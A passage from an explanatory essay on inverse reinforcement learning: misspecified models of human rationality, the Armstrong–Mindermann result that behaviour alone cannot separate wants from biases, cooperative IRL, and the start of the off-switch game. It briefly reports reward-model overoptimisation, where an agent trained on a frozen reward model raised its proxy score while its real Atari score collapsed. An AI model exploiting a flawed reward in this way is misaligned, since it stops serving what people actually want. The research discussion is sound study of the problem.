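|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Is optimal, and sometimes takes each of the optimal actions | (No guarantee, even if the model is correct) |
| Boltzmann-rational | Takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximal causal entropy | (No simple description) | Follows the same model, with any weight on randomness |

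The optimality model tolerates no misspecification at all, since even one wrong turn by the person will mislead it.

The Boltzmann model can be quite wrong about a person and still identify the best policy. Suppose a third path at the fork leads to a park. From the fork, the bakery is worth 1.8, the café 1 and the park 0.2. The person goes to the bakery on 80% of mornings and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. A Boltzmann-rational person would choose the café more often than the park, so the observer's model is wrong. The observer still correctly infers that the bakery is best, because the person chooses it most often.

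The observer does not recover the person's full ranking. The person visits the café and the park equally often, so the observer infers that the two are worth the same. On a morning when the bakery is closed, the observer may take the person to the park, with a regret of 0.8. If the person's slips came from an old habit of going to the park, the observer would rank the park above the café.

An error in β alone doesn't change the inferred ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that a model guarantees the correct ranking for exactly those agents that behave as it would predict for some reward that ranks policies as the true reward does. Two rewards rank all policies the same way only if they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution or multiplication by a positive number. Shaping and redistribution don't affect Boltzmann behaviour, and multiplying every reward by 2 has the same effect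 as doubling β. So the only misspecified agents for which a Boltzmann model guarantees the correct ranking are Boltzmann-rational ones with a different β.

The theorem doesn't apply to the earlier table of assumed β values, where the observer had fixed the café's reward at 1 and roadworks had moved the bakery.

The maximal-causal-entropy model falls between the other two. An agent that follows it may prefer a slightly worse action because that action leads to more options, so the action it takes most often isn't always the best one.

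### A discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9

These guarantees all assume that the observer knows the agent's discount factor and the transition probabilities of its environment. Skalse and Abate proved that if the observer is wrong about either, by any amount, none of the standard models can guarantee that the inferred reward has even the right optimal policies. They expected a small error to matter little, since the inferred reward would presumably have similar optimal policies, but left that question to future work.

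Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. They first remove any differences due to shaping or redistribution, then scale both rewards to the same length. A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in reverse. Any reward that ranks some policies above others is 0.5 away from one that ranks them all equally. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the transition probabilities, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the agent's true one.

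The fork shows how this can happen. Suppose the café is worth 1, the bakery 2 and the person's discount factor is 0.89, so that turning right is worth 1.78 to them. The observer assumes 0.9. One reward that fits perfectly gives −88.22 for entering the corridor and 100 for reaching the bakery:

with the assumed discount factor: −88.22 + 0.9 × 100 = 1.78

with the real one: −88.22 + 0.89 × 100 = 0.78

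An AI that used this reward with the person's real discount factor would turn left for the café. A wrong transition probability can cause the same problem as the new oven at the bakery, because rewards that average 2 under the assumed share of fresh bread can have a quite different average under the real share.

When the observer's error is small, both problems arise only if there are large rewards that nearly cancel. An observer who knew that the corridor was worth nothing in itself would infer 1.98 for the bakery instead of 2, an error of about 1%. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the limits must not exclude the true reward. Setting such limits is easy for one person's walk to breakfast, where it is clear which places could matter, but much harder for everything a person might want. The discount factor is also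 hard to determine, since studies of how people discount future rewards have produced a fairly wide range of estimates.

Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, two almost identical policies can come from almost opposite rewards. Suppose turning left is worth 1. A person with β at 1 turns right on 50.025% of mornings if turning right is worth 1.001, and on 49.975% if it is worth 0.999. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the observed policy could therefore reverse the preference that the observer infers.

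Acting on the wrong preference here reduces the person's reward by only 0.001 a morning, but scaling the rewards to the same length hides how small this loss is. The loss becomes serious if the AI uses the same reward in a setting where the differences between actions are larger.

### When a better model gives a better reward

At the fork, an observer who knows that only the café and the bakery carry reward infers their values more accurately as its model of the person improves. The table uses the example of the impatient person from the start of this section, whose real discount factor is 0.5 and who values the bakery at 1.5. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's real behavior and the behavior the observer's model predicts given the true reward.

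| Assumed discount factor | Divergence | Inferred rB | Squared error in rB | AI fetches breakfast from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.83 | 0.44 | Café |
| 0.7 | 0.011 | 1.07 | 0.18 | Bakery |
| 0.6 | 0.003 | 1.25 | 0.06 | Bakery |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | Bakery |

The observer doesn't need the exact discount factor to get the preference right. Anything below 0.75 will do.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for conditions under which this pattern holds in general. They proved the following bound:

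expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the real and assumed policies

The number c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the reward moves away from its best value. The bound requires *strong log-concavity*, which roughly means that an action can't become less likely as some reward rises and then more likely again as it rises further. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding. Hong and colleagues think that many natural biases meet this condition, although they found a simple navigation problem where it fails.

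Without the condition, Hong and colleagues reached a conclusion as pessimistic as Skalse and Abate's. In any problem with continuous actions, they could construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose data lead the observer to a badly wrong reward. This person deviates slightly from the model at exactly the actions the observer happened to record. Hong and colleagues reasonably argue that real people are unlikely to be biased in this way.

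They then tested more ordinary biases. In grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip off course or cared too little about the future. In a spacecraft-landing game, they misjudged the engines' power or were still learning to fly. In every case, small errors in the observer's model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

To test this with real behaviour, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing the landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then gave the observer a series of models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play. The observer's estimate of where the players were trying to land improved steadily as the share of human-like play in the model rose.

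This is good evidence that a slightly wrong model of people need not ruin the inference, but the test was easy. The observer had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad. Each model in the series was also built to be closer to the truth than the last, whereas a researcher revising a model of real people can't be sure that the changes make it more accurate.

The bounds can also be too loose to be useful. For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most:

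2 × number of actions × largest reward × error in the discount factor / ((1 − assumed factor) × (1 − real factor))

For the observer who assumed 0.9, this comes to 48, while the actual divergence is 0.045.

Skalse and Abate object to the way Hong and colleagues measure the error. Under that measure, rewards of 0.01 for the café and 0 for the bakery are very close to rewards of 0 and 0.01, though the two pairs express opposite preferences. The measure also puts rewards of 1 and 2 far from rewards of 100 and 200, which express the same preference. Skalse and Abate also object to the assumption that exactly one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice. Hong and colleagues made that assumption to separate the effect of a wrong model from the effect of ambiguity.

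The two sets of results are compatible because Skalse and Abate study what an observer can guarantee across all possible rewards, while Hong and colleagues study the case where a few well-chosen numbers describe the reward. A company that wants to know how drivers trade time against tolls is close to the second case. An AI that tries to learn everything a person cares about is much closer to the first, so the pessimistic theorems seem to me more relevant to it.

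### Irrational behaviour as evidence

A bias that the observer understands can make behaviour more informative. Suppose the observer wants to know whether the bakery is worth 1.5 or 3, and the person makes no random mistakes. Someone with a discount factor of 0.9 turns right in both cases, so the observer can't tell the two values apart from their walks. Someone with a discount factor of 0.5 turns left if the bakery is worth 1.5 and right if it is worth 3, so the observer can tell from a single walk. The advantage depends on which values the observer is comparing. If they were 1 and 1.5, only the person with the discount factor of 0.9 would choose differently in the two cases.

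Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how general this is. They simulated people with eight kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and an illusion of control over chance events. They modelled each bias by changing one part of the equation that defines an action's value. In small random environments with 64 possible rewards, an observer who knew the exact bias could learn more from biased people than from perfectly rational ones. This held for at least one strength of every bias except loss aversion.

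The same effect appeared in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge between two others and the driver had one of four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward, so the observer gave the true reward a probability of about 25%, no better than chance. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the observer gave their true reward a probability of about 50%.

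The benefit disappears if the observer doesn't know about the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the observer assume Boltzmann rationality instead, it often did worse than if it had kept its initial beliefs. The same thing happens at the fork. Suppose an observer initially considers 0.83 and 1.5 equally likely values for the bakery, and watches the impatient person turn left on 56 mornings out of 100. If it assumes a discount factor of 0.9, it will conclude that the wrong value is 77 times as probable as the right one.

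A rough idea of the bias was often enough to avoid this. Observers who knew what kind of bias a person had, but not its strength, usually did much better than those who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Observers who knew that a person was short-sighted but used the wrong formula for it usually did much better too. All the people in these experiments were simulated, each with a single bias. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that learning more from biased people than from rational ones still takes a precise model. They also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, which might work for a robot's instructors but not for an AI that learns from everyday life.

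### Richer models of people

One remedy is to infer what people believe along with what they want. Rawat and Rust write that structural econometrics aims to do this by recovering a person's rewards, discount factor and beliefs about the effects of their actions from the same record of choices. Reddy and colleagues, cited by Hong and colleagues, found that learning a person's mistaken beliefs about how a system responds made the inferred reward more accurate.

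An observer needs more varied evidence when it has more unknowns to infer. The impatient person's walks fit a discount factor of 0.5 and a bakery worth 1.5, but they fit a discount factor of 0.9 and a bakery worth 0.83 equally well. If the bakery moves one step further away, the first explanation predicts right turns on 35% of mornings and the second on 42%, so the observer can tell them apart, given that it already knows β and the café's value. It is harder to determine whether the observer could learn a person's biases with less prior knowledge.

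Another approach is to model how far ahead people look. The adversarial method described earlier assumes that people take all future rewards into account. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) instead used several policies that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps. A separate component estimates each policy's weight in each situation. They tested the method on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched the person's action in episodes not used for training.

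| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying behaviour, with no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Varying the planning depth clearly helped, but plain copying still predicted people's actions better. The inferred reward also changed little: its correlation with the reward from the standard method was about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, close to the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a better account of how people plan. The participants' true rewards are unknown, so the study can't show whether the inferred ones are more accurate. The estimated depths were related to personality, but inconsistently. More impulsive people shifted towards shorter planning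 near a vehicle in the crossing task and towards longer planning in the overtaking task, and only the second result was statistically significant.

An observer can also assume a limit on how much reward people lose through mistakes, without specifying how they make those mistakes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) keep every reward function under which a person's behaviour is within a stated amount of optimal. When several people share the same reward function, the observer keeps only the candidates consistent with everyone's behaviour.

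Suppose the observer evaluates the impatient person's choices using a discount factor of 0.9 and allows them a regret of up to 0.3 per morning. If the café is worth 1, the bakery could be worth anything from 0.35 to 1.70. That range includes the true value of 1.5, but it also includes values below 1, so the observer can't tell which place the person prefers. Suppose a second person with the same tastes turns right on 90% of mornings, and the observer allows them a regret of up to 0.05. This narrows the range to between 1.05 and 1.67, so the bakery must be worth more than the café.

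The method can combine demonstrations from people who are each good at only a small part of a task. In one experiment, a 20 × 20 grid contained 20 portals, and each simulated person knew how to use just one. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible score under the inferred reward. As the number of people rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method treats whatever people do often as rewarding, including their shared mistakes.

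A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Five simulated demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made errors with the rest. After learning from all five demonstrators, the model trained with the new method ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32% across different numbers of demonstrators, below the 50% expected by chance.

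The method's weak point is that someone has to supply the limit on regret. If the observer had allowed the impatient person a regret of only 0.1, it would have inferred that the bakery's value was between 0.86 and 1.31, which excludes the true value. The researchers suggest starting with a generous limit and tightening it while checking performance. That is practical when there is a task to score, but measuring regret for a person's wants in general would require knowing the reward that the observer is trying to find.

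## Can the observer learn the agent's irrationality along with its reward?

An observer with the wrong model of a person could try to learn a better one from the person's behaviour. Researchers already do this when they estimate someone's planning depth or mistaken beliefs, but they choose in advance which departure from rationality to look for. An observer could instead assume no particular bias and try to infer the whole process that links the person's wants to their actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone can't support this inference, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

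### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes the agent's skill, false beliefs and biases. For a planner p, a reward function R and a policy π:

p(R) = π

The observer knows π and the environment exactly, and has to find the right p and R.

Suppose an agent always goes right, at the fork and everywhere else. The planner "go right, whatever the reward" turns every reward function into this agent's policy, including one that gives 1 for the café and −1 for the bakery. The agent's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. An observer can construct a planner like this for any policy, so the same is true of every other agent.

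The observer can reduce the ambiguity by watching the agent in more environments if it knows the behavioural model, but not if it has to learn that model too. For example, if the agent goes right in a thousand mazes, the model "go right, whatever the reward" fits its behaviour in all of them.

The problem is serious even if the observer knows that the agent maximises expected reward and is unsure only of its beliefs and its patience. In the earlier example with 20 states and 5 actions, the policy supplies only 80 numbers, but by Rawat and Rust's count there are about 2,000 unknowns: the rewards, the discount factor and the agent's beliefs about where each action leads.

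### What the ignorance could cost

Suppose an AI has to choose a direction for the person at the fork, and knows only that each place is worth between −1 and 1. If it sends the person right when the café is worth 1 and the bakery −1, the regret is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If it sends the person left and the rewards are reversed, the regret is again 1.9. Tossing a coin limits the regret to 0.95 in both cases, and no other choice has a better worst case.

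Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2017, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply to IRL. Whatever policy the AI follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. To see why, compare a reward function R with its exact opposite, −R. The best policy for one is the worst for the other, so for any policy:

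regret under R + regret under −R = best possible value under R − worst possible value under R

At least one of the two regrets must be half the right-hand side or more. Choosing the R with the widest gap between best and worst gives the bound.

One of the 2018 NIPS reviewers of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* found little new in this part, since the theorem was already known. It is also unsurprising that an observer who assumes nothing about the planner learns nothing about the reward. Scientists usually get around such results by preferring simple explanations, and the reviewer thought the paper's main contribution was to show that this doesn't work here.

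### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them. Three absurd pairs fit the agent that always goes right:

| Planner | Reward | What an AI maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Goes right, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Anything, since all outcomes are equally good |
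| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for going right, 0 for any other action | Keep going right, even into a barrier |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for going right, 0 for any other action | Avoid going right |

A preference for short programs doesn't exclude these pairs, because an observer can build each of them from the policy with little extra code. Suppose the shortest program for any pair that fits the agent is a million bits long. Applying that pair's planner to its reward gives the policy, so a short addition turns the program into one that outputs the policy. Another short addition turns this into any of the three pairs, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does. If the two additions total 300 bits, none of the three pairs needs more than 1,000,300 bits. The sensible pair also fits the agent, so it needs at least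 a million bits and can be at most 300 bits shorter than any of these implausible pairs.

A similar argument applies to opposites. Someone who loves the bakery and chooses well behaves exactly like someone who hates the bakery and reliably chooses what they hate. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with a reward what p would do with its opposite. Then:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

The second description has only two extra minus signs, so the two descriptions are about equally complex. An AI that picked the wrong one would work against everything the person wants.

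Both results assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations like flipping a sign or finding the largest number take little code. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair has the shortest program, but they would already need to know which pair is correct. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either. The first pair takes about as long to run as the policy, and the other two can be made nearly as fast if the planner can read the reward function's code.

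The remaining step is to show that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally, since "sensible" here means matching human judgements of rationality, which nobody has formalised. They give three reasons:

- A sensible pair has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.
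- People disagree about what is rational, across cultures and within them, and the same person's judgement can change with the order of the questions.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences for a very long time and haven't found one.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward fits any policy under some planner | Proved |
| Any policy risks at least half of the maximum regret | Proved |
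| The absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit | Proved for a reasonable language |
| A pair and its opposite are about equally complex | Proved for a reasonable language |
| The sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones | Argued informally |

### Would the same argument defeat physics?

Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as an observer combines a planner with a reward. They could also construct absurd pairs, such as empty initial conditions with the single law "everything that happened, happens". Another pair puts the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. Both are at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. If the existence of such pairs were enough to defeat Occam's razor, physicists couldn't use it to find the laws of physics either, and few scientists would accept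 that.

This objection also shows that the three informal reasons are incomplete. They suggest that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the alternatives. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest way to generate it may be to simulate a person with certain wants and biases. In that case, the absurd pairs would have to contain the sensible pair to produce the policy, which would make them slightly longer.

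One answer is that physicists mainly want to predict events, which corresponds to predicting the person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can already do that perfectly. It has difficulty dividing the policy into wants and mistakes, a further step that physicists don't need to take.

But physicists do need the right division between laws and initial conditions to get believable answers about what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose they ask whether publishing nuclear launch codes would have led to a launch. Under the law "everything that happened, happens", changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so the answer would always be that publishing the codes would have been harmless.

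The analogy fails here because a complete policy already includes what the person would do in situations that never arise. An observer can know the whole policy and still not know which actions were mistakes. Physicists can also see the same laws operate on many different starting conditions, while the observer sees only one planner applied to one reward function.

The objection succeeds against the informal step. Nobody has shown that the sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, and the simpler account of a person does sometimes seem to be the right one. If someone says they care about the poor but gives little, and only in public, "they want to look generous" is a simpler explanation than "they want to help, but several biases happen to prevent it".

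The result about opposites still holds, because it doesn't depend on how complex the sensible pair is. A strict version of Occam's razor halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so if the opposite pair were ten bits longer, it would start out about 1,000 times less probable. However, a different reasonable language could make the opposite pair the shorter one, and observing behaviour would never change the odds. The observer therefore needs at least one assumption that doesn't come from behaviour. A few bits of information would exclude the three absurd pairs and the opposite one, but other bad pairs would remain, and the theorems don't show how much more information the observer would need.

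### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a few extra assumptions would help an observer learn an agent's biases along with its reward. They assumed an agent plans the same way across many similar tasks, each with its own reward. The observer represents the planner by a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. The observer can then fit the agent's behaviour by adjusting the planner with the rewards fixed, the rewards with the planner fixed, or both together.

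A shared planner doesn't solve the problem of opposites, so the researchers tried two further assumptions. In one setting, the observer knew the agent's reward in 7,000 tasks, learned the planner from those, and used it to infer the reward in 1,000 others. In the other, the observer knew none of the rewards but assumed the agent was close to optimal. It first trained the planner on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the real agent.

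The tasks were 14 × 14 grids with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. The researchers simulated six kinds of agent, five of them biased:

- One discounted hyperbolically and gave in to small rewards along the way.
- Another discounted in the same way but foresaw the temptation, and took a longer and more dangerous route to avoid it.
- A short-sighted agent noticed only nearby rewards.
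- An overconfident agent underestimated its chance of slipping off course, and an underconfident one overestimated it.

Each kind of agent also had a version that made Boltzmann-style random mistakes. The researchers scored each method by planning optimally for the inferred reward and measuring how much of the maximum true reward that plan earned. The table shows the average scores over the six agents in each group.

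| Observer's method | Agents without random mistakes | Agents with random mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Planner learned by starting from optimal behaviour | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation for an optimal agent | 96% | 48% |

The learned planners did well in both columns, while each fixed assumption did badly in one. But when agents made no random mistakes, an exact calculation based on the wrong assumption did better than a learned planner, because the network could only approximate planning. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximation outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. Their results support this conclusion for the first column. For the second, the natural comparison is an exact calculation for a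 Boltzmann-rational agent, which they don't report.

A version that adjusted the planner and the rewards together, without starting from optimal behaviour, earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward. Yet when the researchers moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72% of the optimal agent's moves, more than any other method and well above the 62% and 64% of the two main methods. One would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since a planner and reward can together fit behaviour very well even when the reward is worthless. The score was 2.6% for all twelve agents, which suggests that the inferred rewards had little to do with the agents' preferences.

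The method also needed 8,000 demonstrations from each simulated agent, in worlds much simpler than a person's life. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, because they use rules of thumb suited to each task.

### Learning less than the whole planner

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) infers only one part of the planner, β, and fits it separately for each kind of feedback because answering a comparison question is easier than demonstrating a task. In simulations and a study with real people, this improved the inferred reward even when people had systematic biases that the Boltzmann rule doesn't describe. Overestimating people's rationality was especially harmful. Fitting a single number works because the Boltzmann rule already assumes that better actions are more likely, which rules out the opposite reward.

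Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues infer beliefs instead. The study treats a professional tennis player's reward as known, with 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and uses the directions of the player's serves to infer how the player thinks each direction affects the chance of winning. This also requires some restrictions on the form of those beliefs. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that observing experts with different planning horizons can reveal both their rewards and their discount factors.

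These methods are more practical than learning a whole planner, but each fixes most of the planner or the reward in advance. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, earlier methods for learning how people act suboptimally also assume a fixed policy. If the person is still learning, such a method could model a beginner's mistakes as permanent biases.

An observer may not always need to find the true pair of planner and reward. Rawat and Rust point to work from 2021 and 2026 showing that some predictions about new conditions are the same for every combination of reward, beliefs and discount factor that fits the data. Bellot and colleagues use the same idea to put bounds on an AI's decisions. This approach helps only if other assumptions have already narrowed the possibilities. If any planner is allowed, every reward function remains possible, and so does every view of what would be best for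 the person.

### Why unlimited data and computing power aren't enough

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion by an argument that doesn't involve program lengths. He imagines giving an AI with unlimited computing power a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and asking it to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes the usual limits on data and computing power, but he considers it wide open.

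A perfectly accurate model of a person's behaviour only lets an AI do what the person would do. To do better, the AI has to know which parts of that behaviour to correct, so its model of the person's mistakes determines how it will act differently from them. Accuracy is therefore a less clear measure of progress here than in most machine learning problems.

For example, an AI that could predict every left turn at the fork still wouldn't know which ones were mistakes. The table also includes what the person would say if the AI asked. That could be very useful, but the AI would first have to decide how far to trust the answer, and it can't work that out from the table.

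Christiano doubts that people can write down the missing model of mistakes. Human decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution, and he thinks describing how those decisions depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is probably no easier than describing all human behaviour. A principled answer to what the brain is optimising might well be "reproductive success", which isn't what anyone wants an AI to serve. Cognitive science might eventually provide an answer, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question was badly defined.

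He accepts that simple models of mistakes work well enough in narrow tasks like driving from one place to another, where it is usually clear what counts as a mistake. He doesn't expect them to work for designing a city or running a company, because people disagree about the aims as well as the methods.

### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann call a belief about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, a *normative assumption* if an observer can't learn it from behaviour alone. People must already share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake.

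Some of these assumptions are easy to state. Assuming that people get what they want more often than chance would allow rules out the opposite pair, and assuming that they care about outcomes, not just about which way they turn, rules out a reward for going right. But neither assumption determines whether the impatient person at the fork has a discount factor of 0.5 and values the bakery at 1.5, or a discount factor of 0.9 and values it at 0.83.

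**Tasks with a known reward.** The observer could offer this person one token now or 1.5 tokens a step later, and assume that they want as many tokens as possible. With β at 1, they will wait on 44% of trials if their discount factor is 0.5, and on 59% if it is 0.9. About 200 trials would usually be enough to tell the two apart. If the discount factor is 0.5, the bakery must be worth 1.5, and an AI that fetches breakfast should go there. But this works only if the person is as impatient about breakfast as about tokens, which the observer also has to assume. Known rewards are most useful when the test closely resembles the situation in which the AI will act, as with Shah and colleagues' grids.

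People can also tell the observer which choices were mistakes. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences are enough for an AI to grasp the difference, and it can then learn much more from psychology papers, fiction and everyday conversation. Without the labels, these texts are just more behaviour to interpret, and the AI has no reason to take a psychologist's account of bias more literally than a dishonest politician's speech.

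In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences don't form two distinct groups. Armstrong argues that letting an irrelevant number influence a price is formally very similar to having a taste for something, and very different from other biases such as racial prejudice or hindsight bias. An AI might then classify the labelled examples correctly but misclassify new ones, and more intelligence wouldn't help if the categories were unclear.

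Language models trained on human writing can now discuss anchoring and tell it apart from a liking for chocolate, which makes the optimistic scenario more plausible than it was in 2020. The evidence is weaker for cases that people disagree about or rarely write about.

Sammy Martin, in a comment on Armstrong's post, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. In the evening, the impatient person may approve of going to the bakery, then turn left the next morning. If they want the same thing at both times, the difference must come from bias. The comparison could reduce the number of labels an AI needs, but it won't reveal a bias that affects actions and approval equally. The observer also needs a reason to trust one source over the other, since people sometimes approve of what sounds admirable rather than what they want.

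**Facts about the brain.** Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside an agent would settle a question that its action leaves open. Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She calls with a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. If she wants money, she has calculated that Bob probably doesn't have those cards. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she has inferred from his confidence that he does. The two rewards are exact opposites and lead to the same call, but examining her reasoning would show whether she relied on the odds or on Bob's manner.

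This works in theory because the steps of Alice's reasoning have labels such as "estimate from the cards". A brain's processes have no such labels, so neuroscientists would have to work out what each one represents. They might still be able to exclude many absurd pairs, for instance by finding processes that compare expected outcomes. Ordinary cases would be harder, because even if they found that a habit-like process caused some of the person's left turns, an AI would still have to decide whether to correct the habit or respect it.

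## Is it safe for an AI to act on a reward it has inferred?

An AI that acts on an inferred reward looks for the actions that score highest under it, and an action may score highest because the reward is wrong. A reward can therefore fit a person's behaviour well and still lead to bad actions. In much of the work on this problem, the AI keeps learning while it acts, which creates other difficulties.

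### A good fit and a bad plan

Suppose an AI has fitted a reward to 1,000 of the person's mornings at the fork. Its values for turning left and turning right are each off by only 0.01. On one morning the person tried a third route, a canal towpath that floods and is worth −10. The AI's reward depends on how pleasant a route looks, and it values the towpath at 3. If each route counts in proportion to its share of the record, the average error is tiny:

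0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 13 = 0.023

The AI still takes the person along the towpath every day, because the towpath's 3 is higher than the bakery's 1.8. The regret is 11.8 a morning.

A low average error guarantees low regret only if the record covers every option well. If the average error is ε and the rarest option makes up a share p of the record, the error for a single option can be as large as ε / p, and so can the regret. With p at 0.001, the AI would need an average error below 0.0001 to guarantee regret below 0.1.

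More mornings would correct the mistake if the AI had a separate reward for each route, but not if its reward can depend only on appearances. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same problem in RLHF. Developers fit the reward model to outputs from one version of the AI, and training then moves the AI towards outputs that were rare in those data. If the reward model can't be right everywhere, the best fit to the old outputs is not the best fit to the new ones, so the AI may not reach the best policy even with unlimited data and training.

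*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an experiment with Atari games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model rose while its actual game score plummeted. Testing a reward model on held-out data may not reveal this problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a reward model can be highly accurate on such data and still fail systematically on some prompts or for a minority of raters.

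One precaution is to keep the AI close to the recorded behaviour, as the penalty for drift does in RLHF. If the AI may take no route more than ten times as often as the person did, it will use the towpath on at most 1% of mornings, for an average loss of about 0.12 a morning. But this limit would also stop it from switching to a rare route that really was better. The AI could also keep learning, so that the person can object after the first flooded walk.

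### A game in which only the person knows the reward

In standard IRL the AI first watches and then acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined the two stages in *cooperative IRL*, a game that later papers also call an *assistance game*. The person and the AI act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ. The person knows θ, while the AI starts with only a probability for each possible value. Each sees what the other does.

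Since the person benefits from whatever the AI does later, they may gain by teaching it, even if that means doing the task less well themselves. Suppose a person makes two office supplies, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the AI then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples, and an expert who ignored the AI would make two of them. An AI that expected this kind of expert would conclude only that θ is somewhere below one half, and would make 90 staples. If the person made one of each, it would conclude that θ is one half and make 50 of each. The totals are:

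two staples first: 2 × 0.51 + 90 × 0.51 = 46.92

one of each first: 1 + 50 = 51

The person gives up 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.1 in the second. In the best solution to this game, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested how demonstrations can teach an AI, using a grid world with 500 randomly drawn rewards. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the AI learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator who chose a path to teach the AI visited other good areas too, and the AI acted with lower regret. But the researchers computed those paths from the AI's inference method, which an ordinary user doesn't know. They acknowledge that in reality nobody can program both the human and the AI to follow an agreed plan.

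Without such a plan, teaching is another source of misspecification. If someone turns left once to show the AI where the café is, and the AI mistakes this for a preference for coffee, it will undervalue the bakery.

### Asking and deferring

An AI that is unsure of the reward has a reason to let the person overrule it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the AI can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the AI off.

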